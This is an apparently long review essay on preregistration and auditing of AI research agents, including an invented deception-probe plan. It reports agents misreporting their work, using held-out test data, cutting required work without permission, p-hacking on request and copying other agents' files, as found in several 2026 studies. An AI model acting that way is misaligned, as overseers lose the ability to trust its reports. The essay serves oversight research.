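In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of their attempts to replicate 16 newly discovered effects succeeded. They credited practices such as large samples and preregistration, and said they had preregistered all their own analyses. One of the researchers was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration.

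Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) explain in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project was originally meant to test whether merely investigating a phenomenon makes the effect shrink. The data did not support this idea, and the project team put most of those results in the supplement and wrote the paper about replicability instead. In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2023) describes opening the files that the paper linked to. She found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither appeared to describe the main analysis, which the team had added about a year later.

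The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice, which Jessica (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, cites the missing preregistration and the selection of measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The study was observational, so it could not have shown whether the practices work, as Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out in an earlier draft quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). The retraction is therefore not evidence that the practices fail, but it does show that experts can get a false statement about preregistration through peer review and into print. Jessica suggests that the authors' reputations may have made reviewers less likely to look for the preregistration.

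An overseer should therefore compare an agent's paper with its plan whenever the paper mentions one. Claesen and colleagues struggled with this comparison because of vague wording and terms that changed between plan and paper. Agents could make it easier by registering the analysis as a finished program, which anyone could then run on the data to check whether it gives the published result.

### When a pilot study costs almost nothing

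Preregistration works partly because human data are slow and expensive to collect. A psychologist who registers a plan in March usually can't know what the participants will do in June. But a language model responds within seconds. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that traditional preregistration can't guard against p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives the desired result) on a released model, because anyone can run an analysis, revise it and run it again. An agent could run a thousand versions of an experiment in the morning and register the most successful one in the afternoon, and readers couldn't tell from the accurate time stamp that the results came first.

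In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) responds to a group of economists who doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She argues that the low cost makes it more necessary. To show how much room researchers have to search for a result, she ran 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. She establishes that there is a problem, but preregistration solves it only if the record includes what the researcher tried before registering.

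Her template therefore asks for that history: how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. The other fields adapt ordinary preregistration to experiments in which AI systems are the subjects:

- **Materials.** Researchers give the exact model version, the settings and the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the results.
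- **Decision rules.** They name the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support. They also say what they will do with refusals and garbled responses. If a language model grades the responses, they specify its version and prompt.
- **Robustness checks.** They list every model and prompt variant they will try, and commit to reporting all of them. Otherwise someone could test six models and report the three that worked.
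- **Staged designs.** A pilot may change the main study if the rule is already in the plan, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

Researchers also attest that they have not begun collecting data. Vaccaro acknowledges that a dishonest researcher can lie about this or about the pilots, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

Vaccaro wrote for people who experiment on AI systems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry for AI systems that do the research themselves. An agent would have to file each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. The software that runs the experiments could file hypotheses automatically, so skipping this step would take a deliberate act. Failed hypotheses would also stay on record,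 and developers could use them to train better agents. Bisht and colleagues expect that it will be difficult to get everyone to agree on one repository and use it.

Such a registry would also need to show how many hypotheses each agent had filed. An agent that registers 500 and announces the 20 that passed has followed the rule, but a reader who sees only the 20 will overestimate how well they are supported.

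There is evidence that agents will help people search for a favourable result. Meta uses an agent to help staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as dropping the readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked it outright whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. Meta now audits completed sessions for this kind of searching. Staff may explore freely when debugging, but Daley and colleagues say that anyone deciding whether to launch a product should go by the measures, pass marks and test length that the team chose in advance.

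Session records like Meta's can show overseers what an agent did before it filed its plan, which is evidence psychologists never had. Nobody can reconstruct everything a human researcher looked at, but software can log every command an agent runs and every file it opens. If the agent can't edit the log, an overseer can check whether it read the test data before filing the plan, and can count the pilots instead of relying on the agent's account. The log covers only the systems that keep it, however. It would miss pilots that the agent's operator ran elsewhere, and it can't show whether the agent's model saw a public dataset during training.

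A safer approach is to test the hypothesis on something that nobody could have tried beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes registering the plan before the next model is released, when researchers can't yet run pilots on it. If waiting is impractical, someone other than the agent can write new test cases and withhold them until the agent has filed its plan.

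### Whether a young field is ready for it

A more basic objection is that preregistration suits fields where researchers already know what to test. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz (2026) summarises an argument by Szollosi and colleagues (2020) that a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, not on the correct use of statistical tests. On this view, psychologists should focus on developing better theories. A researcher with a weak theory can register a prediction, confirm it and learn very little.

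The agent studying deception, for example, could register the prediction that its probe will separate new "deceptive" transcripts from new "honest" ones, follow the plan perfectly and pass. The result would still not be about intent, and the registration might make it look better established than it is. If other researchers adopt the registered test to compare results, a poor definition of deception also becomes harder to abandon.

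*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that strictly following a preregistered plan can commit researchers to a faulty analysis, and that preregistration neither guarantees statistical rigour nor is necessary for it. Maziarz argues that even with perfect plans, the literature would be full of conflicting results, because small differences in design change the outcome and journals reward novelty. Researchers can register whichever design is likely to give a new answer, which he calls "pre-hacking". An AI agent that can pilot hundreds of designs would be very good at finding such a design.

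Defenders of preregistration reply that it does not forbid exploration. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label exploration and argues that a surprising result is more credible if they first report it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered follow-up. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* adds that researchers can register how they will process and analyse their data even when they have no hypothesis to test.

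Labeling work as exploratory or confirmatory answers the worry about stifling discovery, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. In a field without settled theory, most work should therefore probably be labeled exploratory, and agents should register confirmatory tests only for claims narrow enough that people agree on what would count against them. Writing the plan can also expose disagreement. If two reviewers can't agree on which transcripts to call deceptive, it is better to find out before the agent has a result to defend.

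### A registration for the deception probe

The plan below tests a claim narrower than the agent's original one but broader than the evidence so far supports. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On this exact version of the model, the probe gives higher scores to statements that contradict what the model believes than to statements that match it, when nobody has told the model to lie. The plan makes no claim about intent. |
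| History | The agent trained 340 probes on transcripts of instructed lying and chose the best. The log of these runs is attached. |
| Fixed in advance | The probe's weights, the analysis program, and an alarm threshold that flags 1% of the honest training transcripts. |
| Data | The overseer's staff write 40 scenarios that give the model a reason to mislead someone, and withhold them until the plan is public. The model responds 50 times to each, for 2,000 responses. |
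| Labels | Staff first ask the model each factual question ten times in a neutral setting. An answer it gives at least nine times counts as its belief. Two raters who can't see the probe's scores judge whether each response contradicts that belief. |
| Controls | 500 honest mistakes, and 500 lines spoken by dishonest characters in stories that users requested. |
| Exclusions | Refusals, incomplete responses, questions on which the model has no stable belief, and responses on which the raters disagree. The agent reports the number of each. If exclusions exceed 20%, or fewer than 100 contradictory responses remain, the test is inconclusive whatever the scores. |
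| Support for the claim | The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC lies entirely at or above 0.80, and the probe flags no more than 5% of either control group. |
| Evidence against it | The interval lies entirely below 0.80, or the probe flags more than 5% of either control group. Any other result is inconclusive. |
| Exploratory work | Anything else, including other network layers and separate results for each kind of lie. |
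| Departures | A table giving each change, the reason for it, and the result under the original plan. |

The confidence interval shows how far the AUROC might plausibly move with a different sample. The analysis program should calculate it by resampling whole scenarios, because 50 responses to one scenario are too similar to count as 50 independent tests. An AUROC of 0.74 with an interval from 0.69 to 0.79 would count against the claim, though the agent could have made that result sound promising if there had been no plan.

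The 0.80 threshold is a judgement. It is higher than the detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* scored on spontaneous deception, but a company screening millions of messages would need a much stricter standard. Anyone who thinks 0.80 is too low can object before the result is known. They can also dispute the labels, because a scenario might change what the model believes as well as what it says, and the raters would then count a sincere answer as a lie.

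If the probe passes, the overseer could ask for the same test on the developer's next model. The agent could not reuse the probe's weights, because they fit only the first model's activations. It would have to register its whole procedure for training and selecting a probe, then follow it once on a model it had never been able to experiment with.

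## Checking that the reported work was done

Suppose the invented agent files its plan, runs the test and writes a paper reporting that the probe passed. The overseer first has to confirm that the paper describes what happened. This part of a research claim has ground truth in every field. The overseer can check the files to see whether the agent collected 2,000 responses or 1,400, even when people disagree about what deception is and nobody can look up whether a model intended it.

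The records needed for these checks are often missing, as they were for most of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 188 projects by AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. They had to set aside 92, including 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Automated research can avoid these gaps. Ding and colleagues point out that the Robot Scientist projects, which began automating yeast genetics experiments about 20 years ago, logged their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form. An overseer who commissions research from an agent can specify before the work starts that it must keep such logs.

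### Four comparisons

With the records in hand, an overseer can make four comparisons, in this order:

1. **Numbers and logs.** Find the log entry or results file behind each number in the paper. The entry must be for the same experiment, measure and model.
2. **Described method and code.** Read the code for each step that the paper describes, and confirm that the program really uses it. Possible faults include a method that differs from the description or is missing altogether, test answers that leak into training, and, more rarely, a function that never runs or a result typed in by hand.
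3. **Completed runs and original plan.** List every experiment in the plan, ideally a preregistered one, and look for its output. The list must come from the plan itself, because anything the agent wrote later may leave out the same experiments that the agent forgot.
4. **Reported results and a rerun.** Run a sample of the experiments again with the agent's code. Whoever does this may repair a file path but must not change the method.

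Reading code catches different faults than rerunning it does. Shen and colleagues checked the remaining 96 AutoSOTA projects by hand, using AI models to suggest possible problems. In 28 of them, they found that the code had at least one fault or didn't match the paper. The most common problem was an algorithm that differed substantially from the description (10 projects), followed by leaked test data or labels (7). Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but eight of those had faulty code that a rerun alone would have missed.

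A failed rerun also doesn't necessarily show that a paper is wrong. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66. Nobody could run the full method because a model file contained a web page. Shen and colleagues record such a case as "blocked" and use "mismatched" only for results that actually conflict with the paper.

They also built an auditing agent, ReAgent, which runs on GPT-5.4. It reached the same verdict as the human auditors on both the code and the rerun for 71% of projects, compared with 35% for a general-purpose coding agent. When checking code, it caught 23 of the 28 faulty projects and raised false alarms on 16 of the 68 sound ones. An overseer could use it to decide where to look first, but a person would still have to confirm its findings.

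### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) applied similar checks to unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, chose 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and proposed a follow-up to each that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Some follow-ups called for a better method. About half were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

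The scientists also said what a successful follow-up would have to contain. An AI model turned their answers into detailed instructions and grading rubrics, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. The rubrics test three conditions:

- **Integrity.** The submission contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, its numbers must trace to the logs.
- **Completeness.** The paper, code and records include everything the instructions required.
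- **Sufficiency.** The work meets the standard that the scientist set.

A grader can apply all three without knowing the answer to the research question, so the approach is useful in fields without settled theory, provided an expert can say in advance what an adequate study would include.

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. They received the original paper with its code and data, and instructions that listed every condition they had to meet. They had internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

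None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. Only one was complete, none met the scientist's standard, and 114 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed integrity on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents passed it on none. The table shows why submissions failed, and one submission can appear in several rows.

| Integrity failure | Submissions (of 135) |
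|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper falsely claims completed work | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The paper presents hard-coded results as computed | 2 |

Most of the integrity failures in the headline figure involved more than small slips. A single failed item was enough to fail a submission, but 104 submissions would still have failed if passing 90% of the items had been enough.

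The completeness results show that required files or records were missing or inadequate in 128 submissions. These included logs for each random seed and a time-stamped plan written before the evaluation. Without them, an overseer can't trace the numbers or compare the finished work with the plan, even if the agent was honest.

These figures are for particular agents and will probably soon be out of date. None of Claude Opus 5's submissions passed on integrity, while four of Claude Opus 5.5's did.

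### How reliable the grading was

The grader was GPT-6 Astra, the AI model that also ranked first. It graded every submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed at least three of the four gradings.

Lee and colleagues compared the AI judge's verdicts with those of the scientists, who read three AI-written follow-ups to each of their papers without knowing which agent had written which. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a follow-up had achieved its goal. It agreed less often about a paper's major weaknesses (80% of the criticisms that the rubrics covered) and about scientific quality and impact (69%).

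This is good evidence that the judge recognises a follow-up that misses its goal. It is weaker evidence about the integrity verdicts, because the scientists answered questions about the papers' goals, weaknesses and quality and were not asked to check the logs. The comparison also started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could show whether the judge overlooked faults but not whether it found too many.

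*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up study, suggests that the pass rate does depend on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics and passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' work, so GPT-6 Astra's high score is less likely to come from a judge's bias towards its own maker. But nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert, so the count of 114 failures could be too high. The finding that most of these agents' papers misdescribed the work is safer, because even the more lenient judge failed 18 of the 30, and the sample deliberately included submissions that had passed.

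### Why the agents missed their own errors

The agents had several chances to find these faults. To see why they didn't, Lee and colleagues examined the full records of 64 runs. An AI model drafted a list of lapses, and three of the researchers checked each entry. The runs came from seven of the nine agents and did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three best performers.

In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. It treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, the agent noticed an unmet requirement and wrote it up as a limitation, or went ahead with a poor solution, when it could have kept trying to fix the problem. In 21, it cut back the required work without permission. A single lapse was enough to count a run, and some runs took thousands of steps,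 so 58 lenient runs does not mean that the agents' self-checks were usually worthless. GPT-5.6 Sol produced all six runs without lenient self-checking.

In one case, such a lapse survived repeated reviews. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included those families at only one setting. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment on the launcher's list had finished. This checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews, but repeating the check could not have revealed the omission because the checker had no access to the plan.

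Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake on a quantum computing problem. The instructions required results on four benchmarks with two hardware layouts. The agent checked for results with only one layout but recorded a pass for both. For two of the benchmarks, it had skipped the resource-intensive runs on the other layout, arguing that they would give the same result as runs it already had. That argument may well be right, but it doesn't show that the required runs were done.

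On another problem, the same model repeatedly searched its paper for formatting errors and leftover placeholder text, found none, and declared the paper verified. It later read the paper in full and found nine substantive errors the searches had missed. For example, a table listed 17 features of a method, but the paper said the method had 27. A statement that all checks passed is therefore of little use to an overseer who doesn't know what the checks were.

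### Numbers attached to the wrong result

The judge's verdicts show that a submission failed, but give only a rough idea of what went wrong with its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from the agents' papers and tried to trace each one by hand. They excluded 45, mostly because these were settings rather than results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. For 47 of the other 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. The last six values did not appear in the files at all.

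Some examples are easy to recognise as mix-ups. One paper gave a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another credited the new method with the baseline's score of 0.9992. Others reported the result from one random seed as the average over several. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most of the faulty numbers in this benchmark are real but misattributed, and that far fewer have no source at all. If so, better record-keeping would prevent most of these errors. For instance, a program could insert each value into the paper directly from the results file.

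The study shows that agents often misattribute numbers, but it can't show how rarely they invent them. The agents' files contain so many numbers that a wrong value will usually match something. When the researchers altered the reported values slightly, so that they were certain to be wrong, 88% still matched an entry somewhere in the files. A number that an agent made up would therefore usually have counted as misattributed too. The match for the score of 0.9992 is unlikely to be a coincidence, but another could easily be: one paper's figure of 1.57 for computing overhead matched only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

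For the same reason, an overseer learns almost nothing by searching the files for a reported value. In the labelled samples, that test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The overseer needs to know which run produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to identify the run by comparing the words around a number in the paper with the label on each matching entry in the files. When a paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, for example, the program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It certifies a number only if the label fits the paper's wording well enough and none of the nearby wrong values fits as well.

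The human check confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But the program missed about half of the traceable numbers in the sample, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable. A missing certification is a reason to look more closely and should not count as evidence of misconduct. The researchers also gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5, which recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the program's 7. The two work better together. Among numbers not used to tune any of the methods, the program and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

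The program's results also cast doubt on Claude Opus 5.5, an agent that the AI judge had rated highly. The program certified only 14% of the numbers in that agent's papers, compared with 63% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's, although the judge gave the two similar integrity scores. The rubrics contain only two or three items per submission about tracing numbers, so the judge may have looked mainly at headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since they have not labelled enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test it. An overseer can guard against the problem with little effort by checking numbers picked at random from the whole paper, including its minor tables.

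### Applying the check to the deception probe

Suppose the hypothetical agent's paper reports an AUROC of 0.86 on uninstructed lies, meaning lies that nobody told the model to tell. The overseer checks the logs and finds 0.86 in the file for instructed lies. The result for uninstructed lies is 0.74, below the plan's threshold of 0.80. The agent ran both tests and fabricated nothing, but correcting the error removes the paper's main result.

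The overseer should also check that the files hold responses to all 40 scenarios in the plan. If they hold only 36, a message from the agent that 36 of 36 are complete is not enough, because the missing four may be the ones on which the probe did badly.

The overseer should rerun the registered analysis program on the saved responses, which takes minutes. This could give the published score even if the agent had made up those responses, so the overseer should also put a few of the scenarios to the model again and score the new responses. These will differ somewhat from the saved ones because a language model's output varies, and the overseer needs to decide beforehand how large a difference would be suspicious.

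If the numbers, code, runs and rerun all agree with the paper, the overseer can believe that the agent did what it reported. The conclusion can still be false because, as Shen and colleagues note, a consistent project can rest on a flawed assumption or an unsuitable experiment. If the probe responds to something that accompanies lying rather than lying itself, an honest agent will get a high score and log and report it accurately, and anyone who reruns the experiment will get the same score. A matching record also doesn't show what score the agent would have got if it had made a different but equally reasonable choice about which responses to exclude.

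## Finding out how much a result depends on the analyst's choices

The invented agent's probe scored 0.74 on the registered test, below the threshold, but the plan allows exploratory work. Suppose the agent then trains new probes on other network layers and other transcripts, tests them on the same responses, and reports one with an AUROC of 0.84. The number matches the logs, and each choice the agent made is reasonable. But other reasonable choices would have given different scores, and the overseer needs to know how different.

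Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose among defensible ways of analysing the same data. An analyst has to decide what to measure, which cases to leave out, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and the research question rarely settles these choices. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this a garden of forking paths and argued that it causes problems even when nobody is searching through analyses for a desired result. An analyst who runs only one analysis might have chosen a different one if the data had looked different.

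### Human teams with the same data

The most direct way to measure how much a result depends on the analyst's choices is to give many analysts the same data and question. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams' written conclusions also did not follow closely from their estimates. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of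 the variation in what the teams concluded.

It is less clear how much the analysts' own opinions contributed. Bertran and colleagues report that in both studies the analysts' stated beliefs had little association with their results. But when George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the immigration data in 2026, they found that teams favouring tougher immigration laws and teams favouring looser ones each tended to get the answer they would have expected. Nobody had assigned the teams their opinions, so the two groups may also have differed in training or preferred methods.

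Studies like these take a lot of work. One in finance, which Albert Menkveld and colleagues published in 2024, involved 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work. Multiverse analysis needs less. One team lists the defensible options for each choice, runs all the combinations and looks at the whole spread of results. But writing the list by hand is still laborious, and it contains only the options that team thought of.

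### Agents as the analysts

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the finance study with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours, for only $1,558. The agents ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with 100 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a single investment fund.

The agents disagreed, mostly because of a few identifiable choices. Asked whether trading volume had changed, agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. That one choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates. Agents built on different models also tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one standard family of measures, and every Opus agent used another.

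Gao and Xiao then tried to reduce the disagreement by having each agent revise its work after receiving written reviews from other AI agents. 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same, and the agents did not move towards the middle of the range. Next, each agent read the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but they seem to have converged largely by imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

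This was one round of review with simple prompts, and a better-designed review might do more. Still, if agents have read one another's work, an overseer should not take their agreement as evidence that they found the right analysis. In trial runs, some agents found and copied other agents' files until the researchers isolated them.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested directly whether an analyst's beliefs affect the result, which is impossible with human teams because nobody can assign people their politics. They gave each AI agent a persona, a short description in the prompt of the researcher it should act as. On immigration, one persona wanted much tougher laws and the other much looser ones. Both were told to analyse the data rigorously. The other questions were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers'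 mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

For each question, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents per persona analyzed the same data. Each agent tried 100 specifications (complete sets of analysis choices), ten in each of ten rounds, then picked one as its finding. The two sides reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between them was 0.020, or two percentage points of public support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. This gap was 72% as large as the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views.

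The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with public opinion. The gap shrank to 0.008, and the remaining gap must have come from the agents' choices.

The researchers had logged every specification, so they could see how the two sides' results diverged. The results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap widened as the agents looked at their results and decided what to try next, and again when each agent picked its final analysis. In one case, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent both got small negative estimates from the same simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Both responses are defensible, so a reviewer would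 have trouble objecting to either.

An AI reviewer from a different company found no major error in 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%) and passed the two sides at similar rates. Three people with PhD-level statistical training judged each of 40 analyses, and a majority accepted 31 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass was not a strong endorsement. Even excellent reviewers could not have detected the selection, because they saw only a summary of one specification and none of the other 99.

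Personas may no longer affect the results of newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reran the immigration experiment in November with the same prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 agents reported a significant effect in the direction their persona favoured, much the same result as in the original experiment. On two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, no agent did.

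### Beliefs, instructions and verdicts

Telling an agent to find support for a hypothesis seems to affect its conclusions more than telling it that the hypothesis is plausible. Bertran and colleagues ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data, with four models older than those above. Some prompts only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and the results differed modestly between the two. Others told the agent to look for supporting results, and the strongest openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with that prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

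The agents in Miao and colleagues' study received a reminder of their persona's perspective at the start of every round. This repetition may have strengthened the personas' effect by making them work more like instructions than opinions.

Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run. It rejected 57% of runs under the strongest prompt and 21% to 23% under the prompts that did not ask for support. The audit reduced the effect of the instructions but did not eliminate it. An auditor who can see the search will therefore catch some selection that a reader of the finished report would miss.

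Even when the estimates are sound, an agent can misstate what they show. Alizadeh and colleagues (June 2026) gave the immigration question to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ran each 20 times. Giving the agents an anti-immigration persona changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. When a prompt told Claude Code to select findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed about the same, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. It mostly did this by leaving out its rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and significant.

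An overseer who compared only the estimates would have found nothing wrong. If a preregistered plan contains such a rule, a simple remedy is for someone other than the agent to apply it to the numbers and ignore the agent's conclusion.

### Mapping the analyses an agent could have run

Agents can also do the laborious part of a multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent reads a published study's data and code and lists the choices its authors could have made. A second agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen an estimate, so it can't favour options that give a particular answer. A third runs the selected combinations, and a fourth checks the code.

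One project reanalysed ten studies from a management journal, varying the analysts' choices, at a median cost of $56 per study. A conclusion "survived" an analysis if the effect had the published direction and was significant. In most of the studies the direction usually held, but significance often did not. Two conclusions did not survive any of the alternative analyses. In one study, all the alternatives agreed with the published direction, but only 30% gave a significant result. This depended mostly on how the outcome was defined. The conclusion survived in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition and in 2% of those that used a different one, so a reader who doubts that definition has little reason to accept the conclusion. The ten studies were not a random sample, and the percentages depend on an AI's judgement about which options are valid. The method is probably most useful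 for identifying the choice that most affects a result, so that people can debate it. The published papers mostly did not mention that choice.

Miao and colleagues go a step further and turn the spread of analyses into a statistic. The familiar p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no effect. It takes the analysis as fixed and imagines new data. Their m-value (short for multiverse value) takes the data as fixed and imagines new analyses. It is the probability that a sound analysis, drawn from a stated range of possible ones, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported result. For a reported result *t*:

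m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*) and (share with a result ≥ *t*)

The doubling allows for extreme results in either direction. If a result is a typical draw from the range, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The Agentic Bootstrap is a procedure for estimating how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. A language model writes personas for each side of the question and a neutral one. Twenty agents per persona explore the data, and the software logs everything they try. Another model reviews each specification, and those that pass become the comparison set. For a question about immigration, 4,392 of more than 6,000 specifications passed, and the procedure cost about $100. The results ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide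 as the average analysis's confidence interval, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than sampling did.

They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these had been typical draws, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One team's estimate was 12 times its standard error, so its p-value was minuscule, but its m-value was 0.03. Miao and colleagues read the excess as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the comparison set is incomplete.

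A low m-value does not show that an analysis is wrong, because the best analysis may be an unusual one. The m-value also depends on which personas are in the comparison set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a strongly negative result look ordinary without any change to the result or the data. The estimates were fairly stable when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with a different company's model, with 93% of the analyses staying on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

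### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues tested how often agents report an effect when none exists. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The researchers invited agents to explore the data and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analyst who had fixed one test in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

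The false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, not from faulty tests. The researchers took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effects. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as sound tests should.

About two-thirds of Sonnet's reports of a significant finding included a warning near the start that the finding failed some further check or could be due to chance. About half of Opus's did, but only 1% of GPT-6-Luna's. The percentages above therefore exaggerate how badly a careful reader of the Claude reports would be misled. Anyone who collected only the headline p-values would miss these warnings, because none of the agents returned a corrected p-value as the result.

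An overseer also cannot rely on the corrections that agents do make. The usual method is to count the tests and require stronger evidence as the count rises. But an agent counts the tests it happened to run, and that number depends on the data. In a study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it repeated the task on parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

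### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses something nobody can do with a human analyst, which is to erase the agent's memory of the data and have it start again:

1. Save the program that carries out the agent's chosen analysis, and note the p-value it reported.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the program on each. Sort them into a favourable group, where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one, and an unfavourable group with the rest.
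3. Give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt. Record how often they choose the same analysis.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good, its choice does not depend on the result. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the reported p-value is too low, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error.

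Call the reported p-value *u*, and suppose there is no real effect. For an analysis fixed in advance, the probability of a p-value of *u* or lower is simply *u*. But the agent chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the relevant probability is that of such a p-value given that the agent chose the analysis:

P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen) = u × λ

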